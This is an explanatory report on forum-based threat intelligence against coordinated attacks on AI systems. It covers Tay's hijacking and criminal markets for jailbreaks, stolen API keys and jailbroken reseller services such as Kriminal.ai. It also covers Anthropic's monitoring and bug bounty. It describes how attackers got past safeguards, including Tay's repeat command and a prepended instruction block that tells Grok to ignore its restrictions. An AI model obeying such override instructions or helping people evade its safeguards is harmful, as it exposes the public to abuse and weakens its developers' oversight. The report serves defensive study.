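# Monitoring Outside Forums for Early Warning of Coordinated Attacks on AI Systems

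## What is forum monitoring for AI systems, and what attacks is it meant to foresee?

Forum monitoring means reading outside forums, chat servers, code sites and marketplaces for signs that people are preparing or sharing attacks on an AI system. It is part of threat intelligence, the branch of computer security that collects and analyses information about attackers so that defenders can act on it. AI companies do it, partly through specialist firms, because people who find a way around a model's safeguards often show it off or sell it. A company that finds these posts early may gain lead time, the interval between the first visible outside sign of an attack and its wide use against a model.

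Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard early case. Microsoft built Tay to imitate a 19-year-old American and to pick up language from the people who talked to it, and released it on Twitter and several messaging services on 23 March 2016. It stayed online for 16 hours. In that time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), it sent more than 95,000 tweets, a troubling share of them racist, antisemitic or otherwise abusive.

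Much of this started on 4chan, an anonymous message board. *Tay AI*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, puts the bot's first tweet at 8:14 in the morning and the first 4chan post about it at around 2 pm Eastern time. The post linked to Tay's account and, according to IEEE Spectrum, urged readers to flood the bot with bigoted language. The thread drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of what users had got Tay to write. A blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), puts the first thread at 11:00 without giving a time zone, but the two timelines probably agree, since 11:00 Pacific is 2 pm Eastern. According to the blog, the early goading was close to random and did little damage. Then, at about 16:50 (just before 8 pm Eastern, if the blog uses Pacific time), a user stumbled on a function that made Tay repeat any text on command. Five minutes later, someone posted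 instructions on the board with a working example. Microsoft shut Tay down around midnight.

A person reading the board would have learned of a hostile crowd roughly ten hours before the shutdown, and of the attack method roughly four hours before it. Both figures overstate the lead time, because widespread abuse began well before the shutdown. The later sign was more useful because an engineer who reads instructions for abusing a function can switch that function off, whereas learning that trolls have noticed the bot doesn't tell the engineer what to fix.

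Switching off Tay's repeat command would not have stopped all of its offensive replies. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) gives an example of an offensive answer to an innocent question, with no command to repeat anything. It is less clear whether the trolls had taught Tay to talk that way. IEEE Spectrum wrote that they had. The blogger first believed this too, but withdrew the claim after looking for cases of planted text turning up later and finding none. Forum monitoring would also have missed some of the spread. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes people joining in simply because they saw that Tay would write almost anything.

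Microsoft spent hours deleting Tay's worst tweets. Its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in a blog post two days after the launch, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). The company blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and Lee called the gap a "critical oversight". Tay had protections, but strangers found in under twelve hours what Microsoft's own testing had missed. Lee's post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, mentions a lot of filtering, user studies and stress tests, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) notes that Microsoft had prepared stock replies on some sensitive political topics.

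In this report, a coordinated attack is abuse of an AI system by several people or accounts that share a method, tools, access or a plan. Any one of these is enough, so people who have never spoken to each other can take part in one. The definition suits monitoring because an analyst can find a shared method in a post, but not a shared impulse. *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (Walker, 2016) argues that the attack on the chatbot wasn't coordinated, because outsiders constantly mistake a subculture's spontaneous habits for a conspiracy and nobody needs a plan to post offensive things at a chatbot. That is a fair reading of the afternoon, but it fits the evening less well, when people were following posted instructions.

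### Models, safeguards and logs

A deployed model is one that people outside the company can use, either in an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The customer opens an account linked to an email address and a payment method, and receives API keys, which are long secret strings that the software sends with each request in place of a password. Anyone who obtains a key can use the model at the customer's expense. The company keeps traffic logs that record when each request arrived, which account and network address it came from, and often its text, for as long as the company's privacy rules permit.

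Safeguards are measures meant to stop users from getting harmful answers from a model. Developers train the model to refuse some requests. Many add a classifier guard, a separate model that reads prompts and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the defences around the company's model Claude Opus 4, which include a slower layer called offline monitoring. Offline monitors are more accurate than the guard because they don't have to keep up with live conversation, but they find a breach only after it has happened.

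A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Most jailbreaks work on only one question or one kind of question. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so people can share and reuse it. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because the experts it consulted think a model could help someone towards a biological or chemical weapon mainly through long, repeated exchanges over a project with many failure points. A jailbreak that yields one fact won't be enough for such a project. Anthropic also found that discovering a universal jailbreak takes experts considerable effort, and that some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse.

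Finding a universal jailbreak is hard, but copying one takes almost no effort, and this difference is the best argument for watching forums. If every attacker had to find one alone, there would be few attacks and little to read. Once someone posts one, any reader could use it in an attack, but defenders can read the post too. Anthropic pays threat intelligence firms to look for such posts.

### Four kinds of coordinated attack

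Coordinated attacks on deployed models fall into roughly four kinds, which differ in the traces they leave in public and in the company's logs and account records.

The simplest attack is a jailbreak that one person finds and many people use. Tay's last hours fit this pattern. On outside forums, someone posts the method, then others add screenshots, report whether it worked, and copy it to other sites. Tay's answers were also public, but most people now talk to chatbots in private, so outsiders see only what users choose to post. Inside the company, engineers would expect to find otherwise unrelated accounts sending nearly the same wording within days of each other. The number of blocked requests jumps if the classifier guard recognises the wording; otherwise, the company depends on offline monitoring to notice the attack. An outside post is most valuable when the guard misses the wording,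 because it supplies an indicator (a concrete trace, such as a phrase, network address or payment detail) that engineers can search for in the logs.

Other attackers sell access that they have stolen or altered. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network that collected customer credentials exposed in public sources, used them to enter AI services, changed what those services would produce, and resold the altered access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities and other forbidden material. The credentials included stolen API keys, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the lawsuit, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Microsoft sorts the people involved into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users.

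Sellers need customers, so this trade leaves advertisements, price lists, user guides and sometimes the exposed keys themselves outside the company. Inside the company, the most likely sign is a sudden change in how a key is used, such as when a business that used to summarise invoices starts generating pictures at night from another continent. Microsoft read the network's channels, but the messages it reports date from after it had sued and seized a website, when members were guessing at the names of the unidentified defendants and blaming one another. The messages are good evidence that a company can follow such groups, but they don't show that anyone foresaw the abuse.

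Networks of fraudulent accounts are harder to see from outside. One operator opens or buys a large number of accounts and runs them together, for instance as a proxy reseller, a service that sells access to a model through accounts it controls. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which covers illicit distillation, the covert mass collection of a model's answers to train another model, reports one such service running more than 20,000 accounts at once. A reseller has to advertise somewhere, but a bulk customer has no reason to post anything, and neither does an operator who runs the accounts for private use. The model provider's own records show much more, such as accounts that share payment methods, keep the same hours and send variations on one prompt tens of thousands of times. Each request may look harmless, and only the pattern reveals the network. Anthropic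 says it traced the distillation campaigns through network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners, and it doesn't list forum posts among these sources.

The last kind is an organised group targeting one model or a few. In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media and drew millions of views. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports that Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, traced them to a 4chan thread where users made a game of getting past the filters of image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E and Microsoft Designer. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) adds that the users had held daily competitions "for weeks" to find wording that would work.

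A group like this reveals a great deal on outside forums, including its goal, intended victims, failed attempts and winning entries. In the provider's logs, one would look for a cluster of accounts that try small variations on a refused request until one gets through. It isn't public whether the logs held such a cluster in this case. OpenAI said that the Swift images had not come from ChatGPT or its API, and Microsoft said it was still investigating. Bloomberg's "for weeks" suggests that a watcher could have had far more notice than with Tay, but Graphika worked backwards from images that were already famous. Although the thread could be read beforehand, it would have been harder to pick it out then from all the other threads in which people boast about beating filters.

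Real cases mix these kinds. The network that Microsoft sued sold stolen access and also taught its customers how to get past safeguards, and a contest entry becomes a shared jailbreak as soon as someone copies it elsewhere. The distinction still helps monitors decide where to look first. Attackers are visible on outside forums to the extent that they need strangers as an audience, helpers or buyers.

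### The threat intelligence cycle

Analysts work through such material in a loop called the intelligence cycle. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence firm, attributes it to government and military agencies and names six phases: direction (setting the question), collection, processing, analysis, dissemination (delivering the findings) and feedback. O'Reilly's *The Threat Intelligence Cycle* lists five phases, and the Bank of England's *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations*, a guide for its programme of security tests, calls the last phase "review".

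Suppose a company has released a model with a classifier that guards against requests about biological weapons. The team that maintains the classifier asks whether anyone is circulating a jailbreak that gets past it, and whether the jailbreak works on most requests or only a few. These are better questions than "what are people saying about us?" because the answers affect what the team does.

A hired firm first collects a month of posts that mention the model, 12,000 in all, from forums, chat servers and code sites. The next step is processing, which Palo Alto Networks, a security company, describes as removing duplicates and irrelevant material, converting the rest to a suitable format and adding context. Here that means translating posts, recording where and when each appeared, and discarding complaints and jokes, which leaves 1,000 distinct posts that offer a method.

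During analysis, someone checks which claims are true. Testing all 1,000 methods would take too long, so an automatic filter picks out 67 that look serious, and testers try those on the company's own copy of the model. Eighteen have some effect, but seventeen of those yield only a stray answer or a useless one. The other works on most of the test questions, which makes it a universal jailbreak. An engineer searches the traffic logs for the jailbreak's most distinctive phrase and finds eleven accounts using it, the first of them two days after the method was posted.

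Delivery means getting this to people who can act on it in time. The guard team receives a page with the method, the indicators, the eleven accounts and a statement of how sure the analysts are. Senior managers receive two sentences. CREST's *What Is Cyber Threat Intelligence and How Is It Used?* (2024), a guide from a professional body for the security industry, distinguishes data, information and intelligence. In this example, the 12,000 posts are data, the 1,000 sorted posts are information, and the page is intelligence.

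The next step is feedback. The guard team retrains the classifier and tells the analysts that the phrase was useful but the long profile of the person who posted it was not. The team also asks whether the method is coming back in altered form, and this new question starts the loop again.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The filter in this example is fairly good, even though 49 of the 67 posts it picked were false alarms. The arithmetic behind this applies to every detector in this field, whether it scans forum posts or a company's own traffic.

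Suppose 20 of the 1,000 posts contain a working jailbreak. This share before any filtering, 2%, is the base rate. The filter's detection rate, the share of working jailbreaks it flags, is 90%, so it catches 18 of the 20 and misses two. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags, is 5%, so it also flags 49 of the other 980. The filter flags 67 posts in total, and the chance that any one of them contains a working jailbreak is 18 in 67, or about 27%.

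Bayes' rule is the general form of this sum. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

chance that a flagged item is real = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

With the numbers above, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or 0.27. The other 73% are false, because there are so many more duds than working jailbreaks. The 5% false positive rate is the share of duds that the filter flags, but people often misread it as the share of alarms that are false.

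Reducing the filter's false positives would help much more than catching more real cases. If the filter caught every real case, the chance that a flagged post is real would rise only from 27% to 29%. If its false positive rate fell from 5% to 1%, that chance would rise to 65%. The chance also depends on how common working jailbreaks are. If they were ten times rarer, at 0.2% of posts, only 3.5% of the posts flagged by the original filter would be real.

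Traffic logs are harder still, since nearly all use of a model is ordinary. If 1 in 100,000 conversations is part of an attack, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, fewer than 1% of its alarms will be correct. Anthropic calls false positives inevitable in any classifier system, and when attacks are this rare, even a small false positive rate can overwhelm the people who have to read the alarms.

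A second, separate sign can make up for a weak first one. The odds that a flagged post contains a working jailbreak are 18 to 49. Suppose offline monitoring finds harmful answers to the post's wording for 60% of working jailbreaks and 3% of duds. Such a finding is 20 times more likely if the jailbreak is real, so by Bayes' rule an analyst can multiply the odds by 20, which gives 360 to 49, or a probability of about 88%. This works only if the two signs go wrong for different reasons. If the filter and the offline monitor both react to alarming vocabulary, they will tend to wrongly flag the same duds, and the second sign should raise the odds by much less than a factor of 20.

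## Where do attackers gather, and what do they trade?

The people who attacked Tay met on one public board, but those who share and sell attacks on AI models today use many places. How much an analyst can see depends mostly on how open each place is. Openness is also a rough guide to who will be there. Hobbyists and researchers mostly use open sites, while professional criminals are more common behind registration and vetting, though some criminal services advertise where anyone with a search engine can find them.

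### Open boards, chat servers and closed forums

The easiest places to watch are sites that anyone can read: 4chan, Reddit, X, the code-hosting site GitHub, and text-sharing sites such as Pastebin. Open Measures, a firm that tracks threats across social platforms, thinks each platform serves a different purpose. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, the firm's researcher Ryan Aliapoulios sees 4chan as a place where people discover jailbreaks and X as a place to promote them, with links to the communities that do the jailbreaking. He says his view of X is more a subjective interpretation than a result from data.

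Many people who jailbreak models have no criminal purpose. In the survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 129 participants had done it to explore a chatbot's limits, 121 for entertainment and 120 to get information it had refused to give. Similarly, some writers jailbreak a chatbot to get a violent or explicit story it won't otherwise produce. Others post jailbreaks for status, since a working one proves their skill. Security researchers may post in public because they have nowhere better to go. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* points out that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer.

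The same open sites attract people with worse aims. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, documented "sovereign citizens", who deny that the state's laws apply to them, sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions on X and Telegram. It also describes 4chan as a hub for advice on making sexual images of people without their consent.

Chat servers and channels are slightly less open. Discord hosts servers, which are groups of live chat rooms, and Telegram hosts both group chats and channels that broadcast to subscribers. Many admit anyone with the link. Open Measures found people developing jailbreaks together on Discord and selling on Telegram. This split makes sense, because live chat gives someone testing a prompt an answer within seconds, while a seller can paste one advertisement into dozens of channels. *PrompTrend* (2025), which collected jailbreaks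 from online communities, found 42.9% of them first on Discord. That figure covers only the platforms the study monitored, so a jailbreak that began in a private group would count as Discord's if it surfaced there first.

Invitation-only groups include private servers, direct messages and forums that vet their members. *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* (Stevens, 2026) found jailbreak activity in direct messages as well as on forums, GitHub and Telegram between July 2025 and July 2026. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) reports that analysts who embed in these communities have to build a believable character and keep contributing, or they lose their access.

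Some activity leaves no public posts to monitor. The *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from Flashpoint, a threat intelligence firm, describes attackers moving to models they run on their own machines, so they no longer need to ask for help or buy access in public. Flashpoint calls this a major visibility gap. The gap is narrower for an AI company, since someone running a private copy of an open model isn't attacking the company's service. But the company still loses whatever that person would otherwise have posted about beating its safeguards.

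Criminal forums and marketplaces range from beginners' sites that anyone can join to elite forums that admit members by invitation. Some are on the ordinary web, and others require Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studies a collection held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, an academic group, that covers forums on account theft, search-engine fraud, video-game cheating and romance scams. Members come to make money, but newcomers value company and a sense of belonging as much as the lessons. Some members describe jailbreaking a chatbot as a form of social engineering, the practice of manipulating people, which their community already respects as a skill.

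### Prompts, accounts, subscriptions and labour

Jailbreak prompts are the most common goods, and many are free. Members of underground forums give each other step-by-step instructions and ready-made prompts, according to *Dark AI* (2026), a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE. Much of this material is old; Stevens found a free ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023 still on offer. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) found no jailbreaks offered on Telegram in June for Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest models, although one seller claimed to have them for nearly every major model, including older versions of Claude. Such a claim is easy to make, and an advertisement alone can't show whether the jailbreak works.

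Access to a paid account is easier for a buyer to check. One seller in the conversations Dupont and colleagues read wanted $80 for an account whose subscription normally costs $250 a month. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found brokers selling API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Marketplaces also sell session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in, which let a buyer enter someone's account without a password or a second login check. KELA, another intelligence firm, counts more than 49,700 active session cookies for AI platforms on dark-web markets in its *2026 AI Threat Landscape* (2026).

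Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) argues convincingly that stolen accounts are an overlooked market. The buyer gets access to a leading model under the victim's name, and perhaps also the source code or customer data that the victim uploaded. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold accounts, partly because forum members kept reaching their usage limits and wanted a cheap way round them. Proxy resellers sell this access as a continuing service, and some of their customers use it for illicit distillation.

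Other sellers offer subscriptions to "uncensored" chatbots that supposedly answer anything. BI.ZONE found prices from $6 to $990 a month. About 30% of the uncensored models in its study were public models with a jailbreak already installed, and the rest were open-source models trained further to remove their refusals. Buyers can learn little from brand names. WormGPT, the best known, closed in August 2023, and Rapid7 says that later services using its name share none of its code.

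These sellers compete with free models. In July 2026, ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) counted more than 6,000 models with labels such as "uncensored" on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. People had downloaded them over 22 million times in 30 days, though the count doesn't show how many people used the models or what they did with them. Still, someone with a good computer and some skill has little reason to pay for a weak uncensored chatbot. Subscribers mainly pay for convenience and, in some cases, a stronger model than they could run at home.

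The rest of the trade is in tools and labour. Stevens describes software that tries a request on several models and repeats failed attempts, so jailbreaking depends less on luck. Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* reports that buyers also want private prompts and coding agents. Since January 2026, Sophos has noticed more advertisements for people who can run AI for criminals, including prompt engineers. One forum member in the study by Dupont and colleagues offered $120 an hour for help finding and setting up a model for illegal questions.

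### What Kriminal.ai sold

ThreatDown, Malwarebytes' business security arm, published an analysis of the uncensored service Kriminal.ai on 19 August 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reported. The service was on the ordinary web, and Google had indexed it. Its site looked like a young software company's, with a status page, a list of recent improvements and a cryptocurrency checkout. It offered a free tier and four paid ones, from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. On a cybercrime network, its operators denied that it was a jailbreak wrapped around another company's API.

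ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that Kriminal, a paid chat service, ran on other companies' models. Browsers download the code that runs a web page, so anyone can read it. Kriminal's code listed the operators' suppliers by name, with links to the pages where the operators topped up their credit. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the main model for every chat. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, supplied two more for specialised work, and another company supplied web search. Kriminal also offered Anthropic's Claude for long documents, at 15 cents a message compared with 10 cents for Grok, but the code didn't show how the operators got access to Claude.

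ThreatDown then asked the chatbot for its instructions, and it printed them in full. They were a block of text, added to every request, with instructions for the model to ignore its restrictions. The chatbot's output also named the model as Grok 4, but the code listed versions of Grok 3. This mismatch supports ThreatDown's decision to treat the chatbot's output about itself as only suggestive, and the supplier list is much better evidence.

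Kriminal's customers were paying for a web page, a jailbreak that someone else maintained, and a monthly allowance of messages to a model that xAI sells openly. This makes Kriminal a proxy reseller, although its accounts with xAI seem to have been ordinary paid ones. Buyers needed no skill and no xAI account, but all their requests went through the servers of people who sell services to criminals.

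Kriminal may not have had many regular customers. ThreatDown calls it one of the most popular tools on the criminal AI market, but its operators claimed only 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages on its home page, or eight messages per user. Someone who uses a chatbot for work can send that many in a morning. The operators could have made up both figures, though they had little reason to make them so small.

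Other services work the same way. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes one that a forum member posted in February 2025, which was also apparently Grok with added instructions. People who said they had built another much-publicised criminal chatbot complained on a forum about their press coverage. Hughes and colleagues quote them admitting that the chatbot was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

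ThreatDown thinks such services are hard to remove because each supplier sees only its own part, such as the payments or the hosting traffic. The model's developer is better placed to detect them. All of Kriminal's Grok customers reached xAI through the operators' accounts, with the same block of text attached to each request, so xAI's engineers could search their logs for that text as an indicator.

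### What forum members hope and fear

Dupont and colleagues studied what cybercriminals think of AI. They worked with Flare, a threat intelligence firm that employs Paquette and collects about 150,000 posts a day from 170 cybercrime forums and 29 marketplaces. They asked Flare's search tool, which is built on a language model, a single question about how people discuss AI and its malicious uses. It returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025.

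The researchers judged each thread's relevance from a machine-written summary and kept 163 conversations, containing 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. Five forums supplied 135 of the 163. Most of the threads they excluded discussed pornography or sexual images of people who hadn't consented, promised automatic profits from cryptocurrency, or consisted of long lists of free AI tools. The researchers coded the conversations they kept by hand, using many categories from Everett Rogers's theory of how people decide whether to adopt an innovation. They rated about 40% of the conversations as technically unsophisticated and 32% as expert.

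The most frequent theme, with 24.4% of occurrences, was the use of mainstream AI products for crime. Jailbreaking made up about half of this (12.8%), while getting paid subscriptions by hacking or cheating made up only 2.8%. AI built for crime came next, at about 23%. Forum members mentioned 27 such products, 21 of them only once or twice, and often couldn't tell whether a product existed. One member asked where to download a much-discussed chatbot and was told that it sounded like marketing aimed at beginners.

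Members hoped mainly to use AI for fraud. They imagined chatbots that would let them rehearse a con, synthetic voices with local accents for scam call centres, and software agents that would negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised. Many liked open models such as DeepSeek, which they considered more permissive and could run privately. Others replied that a model on a home computer would never come close to the commercial ones. Dupont and colleagues think forum members put so much effort into jailbreaking commercial models because the least restricted models are also less capable.

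Concerns made up 17.6% of the discussion, and half of those were doubts about the quality of AI. Members complained that it wrote faulty code and couldn't handle complex tasks. Some disliked the machine-written posts filling their forums, and a few malware programmers worried about their jobs. Experienced members assumed that AI companies were reading their prompts and generally agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic were helping the police. They also distrusted criminal AI services, which might be traps or might take the data their customers had stolen. People this wary are likely to be careful about what they post, too.

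Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminals were still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025, with real expertise confined to a small core. That finding is now dated, because Hughes and colleagues extended their study to July 2026 and saw forum members adopt Claude for coding in large numbers from January, just as legitimate programmers did. Most used it for routine programming, and beginners still struggled to get anything useful out of it. Jailbreaking remained a major concern, and the methods grew more elaborate as the companies closed off simpler ones.

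The researchers acknowledge three weaknesses in their data. Flare's search may have missed threads written in slang, particularly in languages other than English. An unknown number of messages came from analysts posing as criminals. Skilled criminals may also keep their best methods to themselves, in which case the forums show mostly common knowledge.

The study excludes sexual imagery, so it misses the kind of abuse behind both the Taylor Swift images and Microsoft's lawsuit. The sample also contains no Telegram channels, although much of the selling happens there. The study is good evidence of what cybercriminals thought about AI in early 2025, but because of these gaps it can't show how often people attacked deployed models.

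### Why the firms' totals don't compare

Intelligence firms publish far larger numbers. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* (2026) counted 17.4 million posts about AI and illicit activity in October 2026, up from 8.8 million in September. KELA reported large rises for 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024* (2025). The totals all concern AI and crime but have little else in common.

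| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint | October 2026 | Posts discussing AI in connection with illicit activity, including repeated advertisements | 17,412,884 |
| Flashpoint | January to June 2026 | Posts discussing or advertising AI for criminal purposes | Over 22 million |
| BI.ZONE | Published June 2026 | Posts on underground forums and Telegram channels that mention AI models or tools | Over 7,400 |
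| KELA, in SiliconANGLE | 2024 | Mentions of malicious AI tools; discussions of jailbreaks | Up 200%; up 52% |
| KELA | 2026 | Active session cookies for AI platforms on dark-web markets | Over 49,700 |
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to December 2025 | Threads on cybercrime forums that matched a list of AI terms | 97,895 |

Bitsight and Open Measures describe where the activity happens, and their public accounts give no total.

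Flashpoint's figure is more than 2,000 times BI.ZONE's, mainly because BI.ZONE analysed a set of posts to find out what they were about, whereas Flashpoint counts everything that matches its searches, including the same advertisement pasted into many channels. Telegram accounted for 13.6 million advertising posts in October, about 500 times as many as Signal, the next platform. Flashpoint warns that its post counts are not counts of separate people, offers or attacks. Its total also includes about a million posts on using deepfakes and other AI methods to get past identity checks, a problem more for banks than for chatbot developers.

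Growth rates are no more reliable. Flashpoint changes its searches as the subject changes, so those changes could account for some of October's 97% rise. Channel Insider's *AI-Powered Cybercrime Surges 1,500%, Report Finds* (2026) presented an earlier Flashpoint figure as a rise in crime, although the figure measured conversations. KELA's percentages were reported without the underlying counts, so a 200% rise could mean an increase from 50 mentions to 150 or from 50,000 to 150,000.

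Even the direction of a trend can depend on who is counting. KELA found that mentions of malicious AI tools tripled during 2024, while the Cambridge study by Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of them fell from early 2024 onwards. Both may be right, because KELA's sources include Telegram, where sellers repeat themselves, and the Cambridge study follows conversations on forums, where people had tried the products and lost interest. In the data to the end of 2025, the study's AI-related topics never exceeded 100 threads a month. That is probably an undercount, because the sorting software failed to place 43.7% of the threads in a test on boards devoted to AI. Even doubled, the figure would be tiny compared with the firms' counts, which run into the millions.

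The mix of subjects varies just as widely. Jailbreaking public models accounts for more than 77% of the posts in BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) and 12.8% of the occurrences coded by Dupont and colleagues. BI.ZONE covers Telegram as well as forums, and its posts extend past a spike in jailbreak talk that began in December 2025, after several major models came out. Dupont and colleagues stopped collecting in July 2025 and selected whole conversations by hand. Either percentage would be a poor basis for deciding how many analysts an AI company assigns to jailbreaks, because it mostly reflects how the study chose its sample.

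These firms also sell monitoring, so they benefit when the threat looks large. Flashpoint's monthly report ends with an invitation to request a demonstration, and BI.ZONE recommends its own AI product. Both Dupont and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have a motive to exaggerate. The motive doesn't prove that they do. BI.ZONE also reported that code from jailbroken models mostly fails to run, which makes the threat look smaller, and Dupont and colleagues reached their sceptical conclusion using a vendor's data, with one of the vendor's employees as an author. The firms' reports are most useful for their examples of what is on sale and where. Their totals don't show how many different jailbreaks for a given AI company's model are in circulation, or how many of them work.

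## What do AI companies watch, and what have they found?

An AI company can't learn from the intelligence firms' totals whether a jailbreak that works on its own model is circulating. Anthropic has published the fullest account of trying to find out. It mostly covers jailbreaks that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it includes little about the fraud, account theft and sexual images that make up much of the criminal trade.

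### Three targets

Anthropic added forum monitoring to its plans late. In October 2024, it described the safeguards it was building for more dangerous models. It expected to learn of new jailbreaks from its own monitoring software or from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. It also planned to share threat intelligence with partners, but didn't mention collecting any from forums.

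By May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was paying outside firms to monitor forums. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists what the firms look for: universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; black markets for jailbreaks; and leaked API keys, especially those from organisations that Anthropic has exempted from its classifier guards.

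Anthropic worries most about public universal jailbreaks because it thinks they are the most likely route to a catastrophe. Most models without classifier guards already have well-known universal jailbreaks, so an amateur who needed weeks of help making a weapon could look one up. The guards make these jailbreaks much harder to find. In a public challenge that used an earlier version of the guards, 339 people got the model to answer the first of eight chemical weapons questions, but only four got it to answer all eight, which took them about 50 hours on average. Reusing a posted jailbreak might still take some work, since even people who had gotten answers to seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last.

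The firms also watch black markets, because a jailbreak sold in private may never turn up in a search. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a weapon-maker would get a jailbreak this way. The seller would have to find it well before the bounty hunters and the people who post in public, then sell it only to buyers who kept quiet. The weapon-maker would have to be one of those buyers and accept the risk of getting caught trying to buy it. This reasoning holds only if the people who never report jailbreaks to Anthropic are fewer or slower than those who do, so evidence of a busy private market would undermine it.

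Leaked keys matter because someone with an exempt key doesn't have to get past the guards. The model may still refuse, but jailbreaks that overcome a model's own refusals are the common kind. Exemptions are not rare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, mentions a life sciences company that can use up to 10,000 of them and a few hundred other exempt users, besides government customers on isolated networks. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations only to the employees who need them, which should leave fewer keys worth stealing. Even so, its assessment of the risk that an exemption will be abused has become slightly less confident, going from "unlikely" in 2025 to "unlikely, though not implausible" in 2026, when it also said it expected to grant more exemptions.

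### What a universal jailbreak is worth

Black market prices can also help Anthropic judge whether its bug bounty pays enough. Anthropic hoped the bounty would attract universal jailbreaks that people might otherwise have sold or kept to themselves. If the firms it hires saw universal jailbreaks selling for more than the bounty, Anthropic would have reason to think that some finders were selling them instead of reporting them.

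In May 2025 the bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000. Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour. It promised to investigate any change that seriously weakened its safety argument and to act within 30 days. If the bounty was too low, the company might raise the rewards, recruit more researchers or redesign the programme.

By February 2026 the maximum was $45,000, or $900 an hour for the same 50 hours. Anthropic doesn't say whether market prices influenced the increase. On average, more than 100 hackers a month had taken part since May 2025. They sign a confidentiality agreement, work through a free account that Anthropic monitors, and try to get useful answers to eight biology questions that the guards would normally block.

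The bounty is hard to compare with a market price because it pays once, while a seller can sell the same text many times. A hundred sales at $500 each would bring in $50,000, which is more than the bounty, even though each sale is for far less. Analysts would therefore need to estimate a seller's total income, and advertisements rarely include enough information for that. The advertised jailbreak may also not work.

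Any of those hundred buyers could also take the $500 jailbreak to Anthropic and claim a bounty of up to $45,000, if they could get into the programme and nobody had reported it first. The more widely someone sells a jailbreak, the sooner a buyer is likely to report it. A high bounty should therefore push sellers towards fewer, more trusted customers. Fewer people would then have the jailbreak, but the trade would also be harder for a hired firm to see.

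Anthropic hasn't published a market price for a weapons-related jailbreak. The prices in other studies, such as BI.ZONE's for uncensored chatbots, are for different goods.

### Nine months without a find

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its safeguards since upgrading them in May 2025. The firms it hires had not found one in private spaces either. Anthropic admitted that it couldn't easily tell whether there were none there or the firms had failed to get into the right places.

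Bounty hunters and outside testers found jailbreaks during those months, and Anthropic fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. According to Anthropic, government testers in the United States and Britain have also found universal jailbreaks, some of them tailored to its defences, and built software that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Skilled people could therefore make universal jailbreaks, but it was unclear whether anyone was sharing them.

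In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on 10 to 20% of days, or less. At those rates, there would have been about 18 to 36 such days in six months, but Anthropic knew of none in more than six months. It concluded that such jailbreaks are rare.

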